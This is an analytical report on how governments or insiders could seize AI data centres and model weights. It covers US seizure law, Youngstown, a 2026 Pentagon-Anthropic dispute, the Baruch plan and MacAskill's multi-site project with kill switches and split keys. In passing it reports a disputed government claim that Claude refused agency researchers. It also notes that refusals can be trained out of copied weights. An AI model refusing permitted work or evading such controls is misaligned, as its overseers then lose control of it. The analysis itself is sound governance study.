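If the UAE seized the campus in Abu Dhabi, it would probably lose its supply of American chips. The US government would face much less outside pressure if it seized a data centre in Texas. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and so are most of the engineers. The operator is usually American too, and the US government licenses chip exports. Taiwan could still hold up future chips, but the main restraints would have to come from American law and the people who carry it out.

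### Legal routes in the United States

The government can gain use of an AI system in several ways, most of which leave the hardware in the company's custody.

| Route | What the government gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950 | The company must accept the government's order and fill it before others | It is unclear whether the government can demand a product that the company doesn't sell |
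| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 | The president can take over and run a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces | Congress wrote it for factories, and nobody has tested it on a data centre |
| Emergency control of communications | In war or under threat of war, the president can close or take control of communication facilities | A data centre may not count as one |
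| Emergency economic powers | The president can freeze property in which foreigners have an interest | A freeze does not normally transfer title |
| Taking with compensation | The government becomes the owner | Congress must authorise it, and the owner must receive fair payment |
| Purchase | The government buys shares or the whole company | The owners can refuse |

The Defense Production Act gives the president power over companies but not over employment contracts. The president could therefore order an AI company to serve the army, but its engineers could still resign.

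Buying is a government's gentlest option. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly with grants it had already promised the company.

If the owners refuse to sell, the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use as long as it pays "just compensation". This probably applies to model weights too, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. An owner who receives fair payment generally cannot stop the taking. Investors might accept the money, but shareholders who wanted a say in how the company used its AI would lose that say.

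### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government, and they did so under protest while the companies sued.

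Truman's lawyers argued that the Constitution itself, rather than a statute, gave the president enough power. On 2 June the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to authorise such a seizure belonged to Congress. The president could then take property under Section 18 and under a part of the Defense Production Act that Congress let lapse in 1953, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either law.

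Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who seized an AI company under Section 18 would have a much better case than Truman did.

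Truman disagreed with the ruling but returned the mills the same day. The workers then went on strike for about seven weeks.

### Why the ruling worked

The custody argument treats the party with custody as one person. Truman commanded the army, and the Supreme Court had almost no force of its own. But to keep the mills, Truman needed Sawyer, the mill managers, government lawyers and perhaps soldiers, and each of them had to decide whom to obey.

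Suppose a court orders the government to return a data centre, and the president tells the colonel guarding it to stay. If the colonel defies the president and the president prevails, the colonel's loss is 6 (his career, say). If he defies the court and the court prevails, his loss is 10 (perhaps from a prosecution). He does better by obeying the court if he thinks its chance of prevailing is above 6/16, or 37.5%.

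Everyone else in the chain of command faces a similar choice, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If they all think the court has a 90% chance of prevailing, they obey it and it prevails. At 20%, they stay with the president and the court loses, even though the law is the same.

Formal rules can therefore bind a government that holds the hardware, as long as the people it depends on expect one another to follow those rules. The five-country data centre has no such protection from its host, because the host's soldiers do not normally take orders from a treaty organisation.

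### When that support fails

An emergency can change the colonel's decision. If the penalty for disobeying an order rises from 6 to 30 in wartime, he will disobey only if he is at least 75% sure that the court will prevail.

Truman was unpopular, the war was limited and Congress had not backed him, all of which favoured the Court. Courts have constrained other presidents less. In 1861, early in the Civil War, Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that President Lincoln could not suspend the right to challenge a detention in court. The army refused to produce the prisoner, and Lincoln continued the suspension.

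In April 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, out of his office after he defied a wartime labour order. President Roosevelt had the army seize more of the company's property that December. A judge ruled the December seizure unlawful a month later, but the army kept control during the appeal, which the government won.

Even a government that would obey a court ruling may finish using the system before the ruling comes. The steel case was fast, and it still took 55 days from the seizure to the final decision. A government that needs only a month of sole control would be done by then.

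AI could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a president needs. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military work, and could therefore lend itself to coups. A court's ruling would matter less if software did the work of officials who might have refused to defy it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fought over what the government could do with a model it already had. Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

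The fullest account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible. The department maintained that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

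On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

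On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

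The department justified the designation partly by the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do this. An installed model does not change on its own, and the company cannot access it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its contractors test before installing it.

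The two restrictions were therefore only promises in a contract. If the department had broken them, Anthropic might not have found out and could not have stopped it, because the installed model needs no service from its maker. SpaceX, by contrast, could slow Ukraine's drones within hours because they depended on its satellites.

Training is the only control that stays in a model after delivery, because it affects which requests the model refuses. But someone with a readable copy of the weights can often train the refusals away.

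Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the first law covered covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. It also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views.

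According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin had interpreted similar evidence differently. The health agency in her record was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude, but the company told the department before the designation that it had no objection. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the second law also required malicious intent.

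The same appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict". Judges may therefore defer to the government in wartime, so it may not need to disobey them.

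The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

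The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court decided whether it could. It had a practical reason to prefer a deal, because taking the installed model would not have given it the next one. On 4 March, after the designation, a senior official was still sending Anthropic draft contract language, and in April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's newer model.

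### Bostrom's worldwide shareholders

Bostrom hopes that selling AGI companies' shares worldwide will give more people a reason to oppose a seizure. His example is a single American company in which no country may own more than a fixed percentage, such as 20%. The US government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell, but it could still regulate the company and even halt its work.

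Opening share ownership to everyone does not guarantee that everyone has influence. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and the public held the rest in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

He offers several ways to make the government's promise more believable:

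| Measure | Why it might deter the government | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges, renewed from time to time | Breaking them damages its reputation | A later government may not care |
| Laws, treaties and foreign holding companies for intellectual property | Owners can go to court | Congress can change a law, and a copy of the weights at home is enough to run the model |
| Data centres and weights abroad | A seizure would not capture everything | It would still capture whatever is at home |
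| Kill switches controlled by other countries | They could halt the American data centres | The government could order the American chipmaker to remove them |
| Shares for influential people | They would lose money in a seizure | The government could pay them off |

The kill switch works like the expiring licences for chips. Suppose nine countries each send regular signed messages, and the data centres run only while messages from at least four of them keep arriving. Six countries would then have to stop sending to halt the project, so no single government could shut it down. But after a seizure, Washington would need only four of the nine to keep sending, and some of them might be close allies.

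Foreign shareholders also create a weakness, because American emergency powers cover property in which foreigners have an interest. The president might be able to freeze their shares, including their votes and dividends, without seizing the company's buildings.

Some readers object that the proposal would give an enormous windfall to founders and early investors who, they think, made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers that governments could tax very large gains heavily, as long as the rate stayed well below 100%. But a tax that rises in steps can turn into expropriation, as Venezuela's royalties did before the government demanded majority ownership.

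Another objection is that executives may use the company for their own ends. Bostrom regards the split between company and government as a safeguard, because each could block the other. That safeguard fails if the government takes over the company, which is the risk his commitments are meant to reduce.

He wrote in 2025, when Anthropic was still private. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Listing moves the company closer to Bostrom's model but does not give its shareholders any of the government promises.

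### Seizure from inside

Executives or staff can also take control by running the site and ignoring the board. Allen Wu did this at Arm China for almost two years, but only because local officials kept recognising his seal. In a country where courts and police act quickly, an executive who locked out the board could expect the police to intervene within days. The custody argument is much weaker when applied to insiders, because they usually cannot keep the state out.

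Staff can also force a board to back down without taking anything. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and most of the board left.

Secret copying is harder for the police to undo. An administrator with enough access could copy the weights before anyone noticed, so a company has good reason to require several people from different departments to approve any access. Insiders are most dangerous when the government supports them, because the police will then not intervene.

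## Could a shared AI project be sited so that no host gains by seizing it?

Courts, treaties and chip locks are all meant to restrain a host that holds an entire project. The members could instead spread the project over several countries, so that no host would gain much by seizing its part. American advisers proposed this for nuclear plants in 1946.

### The plan for atomic plants

That January the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second most senior official, how countries could control atomic energy together. Five consultants did most of the work. They were led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, and included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Their study, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (Barnard, Oppenheimer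 and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

The Authority would own and mine the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still run small research reactors and, later, some power stations under licence. The consultants didn't trust a system in which countries ran the dangerous plants and inspectors checked them. According to Atomic Archive's text of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they thought it far easier to spot a plant that should not exist than to tell whether someone was misusing a lawful one.

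But the consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend the plants it owned against their host countries, and that a UN guard would be "little more than a token". They relied instead on a charter that would spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs.

The plan also depended on a delay. According to Atomic Archive's text, a seizer would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The seizure would warn the other countries, which could use that year to prepare. To lengthen the delay, the Authority would choose designs that were hard to misuse, keep stocks small, and "denature" its material, which meant mixing it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that denaturing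 does not work, although experts then believed it did. The delay might therefore have been shorter than the consultants expected.

An AI project would have much less natural delay between seizure and use. A seized reactor is several steps away from a bomb, but a data centre that is running a model already does what the seizer wants. If the host could use the system on the first day, the other members would have no time to act on the warning. They would need chip locks or encryption to create the delay that bomb-making provided in 1946.

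### Why nobody built it

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. OSTI's *International control* explains that the consultants had left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added penalties for violators and said no country should be able to veto them in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish its own violators.

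The negotiators spent much of their time arguing over the veto, though it probably mattered little. Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* quotes the Canadian delegate, General McNaughton, as saying that forcing a great power to comply would mean war whether or not it had a veto. A voting rule could make that war lawful without making the violator give up a plant. The same applies to a treaty that lets the members of a shared AI project vote to punish a host.

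The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, for which the United States would give nothing comparable in return. Washington could then have left the agreement with valuable information. The existing plants would also stay in the United States while the Authority built others elsewhere. Atomic Archive's text of the chapter on the transition reassures Americans that their country would be in a strong position if the plan collapsed halfway, which also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse.

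Soviet leaders also disliked having foreign inspectors and plant managers on their territory. Shils thinks they saw their closed borders as one of their best defences. In March 1947 Gromyko called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and said it would let American capitalists dominate the Soviet economy. A host that wants secrecy may therefore refuse a site that would protect it from the other hosts.

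The Americans also had not settled who would choose the locations. In the US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* from August 1946, Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's aides, said the Authority could not have unlimited power to decide. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, suggested letting the UN's Military Staff Committee approve large plants. But this committee answered to the Security Council, where the great powers had a veto.

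At the same meeting General Cabell suggested giving the parts of the remaining bombs to several powers, so that no country could use the bombs alone. The Security Council would call for the parts when it needed them. His colleagues objected that a great power could veto the request and that assembling the bombs would take too long. Splitting the key to a model's weights resembles his idea and has the same drawbacks.

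The siting plan interested the Soviet Union for a time. In August 1947 Gromyko tentatively approved of quotas for how much atomic activity each country would host. The majority on the Commission, exasperated by his reversals, did not pursue the idea, which Shils regards as a missed chance. By November 1948 a draft directive to Soviet diplomats called quotas useless without a ban on atomic weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

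The Commission adopted its report on Baruch's proposals in December 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan. Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The plan failed before anyone built a plant under it, so its history shows how hard such a bargain is to reach but not whether balanced siting would have deterred seizure.

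### What happened at shared enrichment plants

Some European countries later shared plants for enriching uranium, the process that makes it usable in most reactors and, if taken much further, in bombs.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, has plants in all three countries. It also runs one in New Mexico, but the United States does not get the technology, because the centrifuges arrive as "black boxes" whose workings are kept secret from the host. France accepted similar terms when it replaced its older enrichment plant at Tricastin.

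If Washington seized the New Mexico plant, it could probably keep the centrifuges running for years, but it could not easily build more. It could also take some apart to learn how they work, so the arrangement mainly delays a determined host. Seized AI chips are similar, since a host would not learn how to make them by running them.

Urenco's technology spread without anyone moving its centrifuges out of the Netherlands. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, had access to centrifuge designs. He took what he learned to Pakistan, which built its own enrichment plant. A shared AI project would face the same danger with model weights, which are easier to use than a set of drawings.

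France's older plant at Tricastin belonged to Eurodif, a company with several national shareholders. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion for the plant and acquired an indirect 10% stake, which entitled Iran to a share of the enriched uranium. After the 1979 revolution Iran cancelled much of its nuclear programme and stopped paying, but it later demanded its money and its uranium. France refused to deliver the uranium, and the two governments argued for more than a decade before France finished repaying the loan with interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any uranium from the plant.

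The dispute shows that a host can shut out a shareholder without seizing anything, just by not delivering. France was not simply a host that took a partner's property, though, because Iran had broken off its own contracts. A member of an AI project whose share consists of remote access to a data centre abroad is in Iran's position, and would be better placed with chips on its own territory.

### Half in the United States, half elsewhere

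In a January 2026 Forethought note, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a design for an international AI project that combines siting with technical controls. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries shared communication satellites, and presents it as a best guess whose details are probably wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four make essential parts of the chip supply chain. The design gives them several protections against a host that takes over:

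- **Siting.** Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in one or more of the other founding countries.
- **Kill switches.** The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.
- **Encryption.** Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.
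- **Votes.** Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

MacAskill says the switches and encryption are meant to stop the United States from taking full control after the project creates AGI. He would give the country half the compute and 52% of the equity because he doubts it would otherwise join. Electricity is also generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries.

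The voting rule relies heavily on its requirement that six of the nine founders agree. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, and the rest would go to other countries and investors. If only the founders had bought voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone, but it would still need five other founders to agree. Decrypting the weights also takes six founders, so six of the other eight could do it without the United States.

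If every founder's kill switch worked on every site, a US government that seized the American half could disconnect that half from the switches and then shut down the other half. It would then have the only working part of the project. The members could avoid this by requiring several founders to agree before anyone shut down a site, but the seizer's allies could then block a shutdown.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would let other governments hold the switches. He mentions a milder variant, credited to the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. No founder, including one that seized hardware, could then shut down its partners' sites.

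Whether a founder can deter seizure by threatening to destroy its own chips depends on where those chips are. Suppose Britain's chips are in Britain and the United States seizes the American half. Destroying the British chips would only make the United States relatively stronger. The threat works if Britain's chips are in Texas, but then Britain needs a way to destroy them from abroad. Soldiers could cut the cables before Britain sent the command, so the chips would need licences that expire unless Britain renews them.

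### What a seizer would get

MacAskill does not specify how the other eight founders would divide their half of the chips. If they divided it equally, each would host 6.25% of the total, compared with 50% for the United States.

The table compares this with other plans for a project of 100,000 chips. The last column shows how much computing the seizer would get in three months, measured in days of the whole project's output. The table assumes that the locks hold and that the other members refuse to renew the expiring licences. Each licence lasts 30 days, and renewals are staggered so that some chips stop each day. In the mixed plan, every site has the same mix of owners, the United States owns half of all the chips, and the partners immediately destroy their chips at the seized site.

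| Plan | Seizer | Chips at the start | Use in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | Host | 100% | 90 days |
| One site, expiring licences | Host | 100%, falling to zero in 30 days | 15 days |
| Half in the US | United States | 50% | 45 days |
| Half in the US | Any other founder | 6.25% | 5.6 days |
| Half in the US, mixed ownership | United States | 25% | 22.5 days |
| Equal shares | Any founder | 11.1% | 10 days |
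| Equal shares, expiring licences | Any founder | 11.1%, falling to zero in 30 days | 1.7 days |

Spreading the chips equally among hosts protects better against a host that expects to win within a few weeks, while locking them with expiring licences protects better against one that needs a year. If the chips were locked and all at one site, a host that seized it would get 15 days of full use before the last licence expired, and then nothing. If they were split equally among nine hosts and not locked, a host would get a ninth of the project for as long as the chips lasted, and would need 135 days to reach the same total.

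Spreading the chips across hosts also leaves the partners with chips they could use to respond to a seizure, which licences alone do not do. If nine partners held equal shares and one seized the chips it hosted, the other eight would have eight times as many chips as the seizer, provided that they worked together and could run the model. If all the chips were at one site, the other partners would have none. A host seeking a decisive lead must outpace its former partners, so its chances are reduced both by its limited share and by the chips they keep.

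The comparison is less reassuring for the United States, because it has so many chips outside the project. Suppose the project had 20% of the world's AI compute, and the remaining 80% were distributed according to Epoch AI's estimate that 72% is in the United States and 18% is outside both the United States and China. Under MacAskill's split, the United States would have about 68% of the world's compute after a seizure, and all the other founders together would have at most 24%. With equal shares, the United States would have 60% and the other founders at most 32%.

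Siting would alter the balance only if the project were very large. If the project's compute were split equally, a seizure would leave the United States with less than half of the world's compute only if the project held more than about 36% of it. Under MacAskill's split, the United States would have at least half however large the project became. MacAskill would ban members from training leading models outside the project, but a government that had seized the data centres would be unlikely to obey the ban.

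The locks also protect less against the United States than against other hosts, because it could order American chipmakers to help bypass them. Siting and licences could make seizure nearly worthless to New Zealand or the Netherlands, but these hosts are the least likely to gain a decisive lead anyway.

### What spreading costs

Every extra site gives thieves another place to try. If each site independently had a 2% chance a year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 17% with nine sites. A thief would also choose the weakest site. MacAskill lists the larger number of participants as a security drawback. The members could run their most capable model at only a few sites, but then the other hosts would have chips without the best model, which would weaken the balance between hosts.

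Distance slows training too. Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, and the sites have links of one terabit per second. Sending a full set of updates takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, training runs at less than 40% of its normal speed. If they exchange updates only after every 100 steps, the exchanges add less than 2% to the training time. Google DeepMind researchers described a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, in 2023. But exchanging updates less often can make training less effective, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

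The method also puts a complete model at every site during training, so every host has something to copy. Training at one site avoids that, but it gives that site's host the newest model before anyone else. In MacAskill's plan that host would probably be the United States, which would have by far the largest share of the chips. The members could run finished models at many sites much more easily, so spreading the work across sites suits running models better than training them.

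False alarms become more likely as more governments hold a switch. If each of the nine founders had a 2% chance a year of shutting the project down by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would again be about 17%. In Finnveden's variant, a mistake by a small founder would destroy only its own chips, but the loss would be permanent. Replacing 6,250 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $190 million.

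Requiring several founders to agree would make false alarms rare but would let a few of them protect a country that seized the project. If six of the nine had to approve a shutdown, four refusals could block it. If the United States were the seizer, it would need only three other founders to refuse with it. Many of the founders depend on the United States for their defence and might hesitate to vote against it.

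A member with no other remedy could threaten to bomb the seized data centre. A strike, like Iran's on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, does not depend on a lock, a cable or the host's cooperation. MacAskill mentions strikes, but as a threat some countries might make against a United States that built AGI alone, not as a response to seizure.

A strike would not recover the chips or any copies of the weights, though. The threat is believable against a small host but hardly against the United States, because Britain is the only other founder with nuclear weapons and the rest would be attacking a far stronger power. Members would also be most tempted to strike when they thought a decisive lead was close, and a false report of a seizure could then start a war. Spreading the sites lowers the danger a little, because members who still have their own chips have less need to strike quickly.
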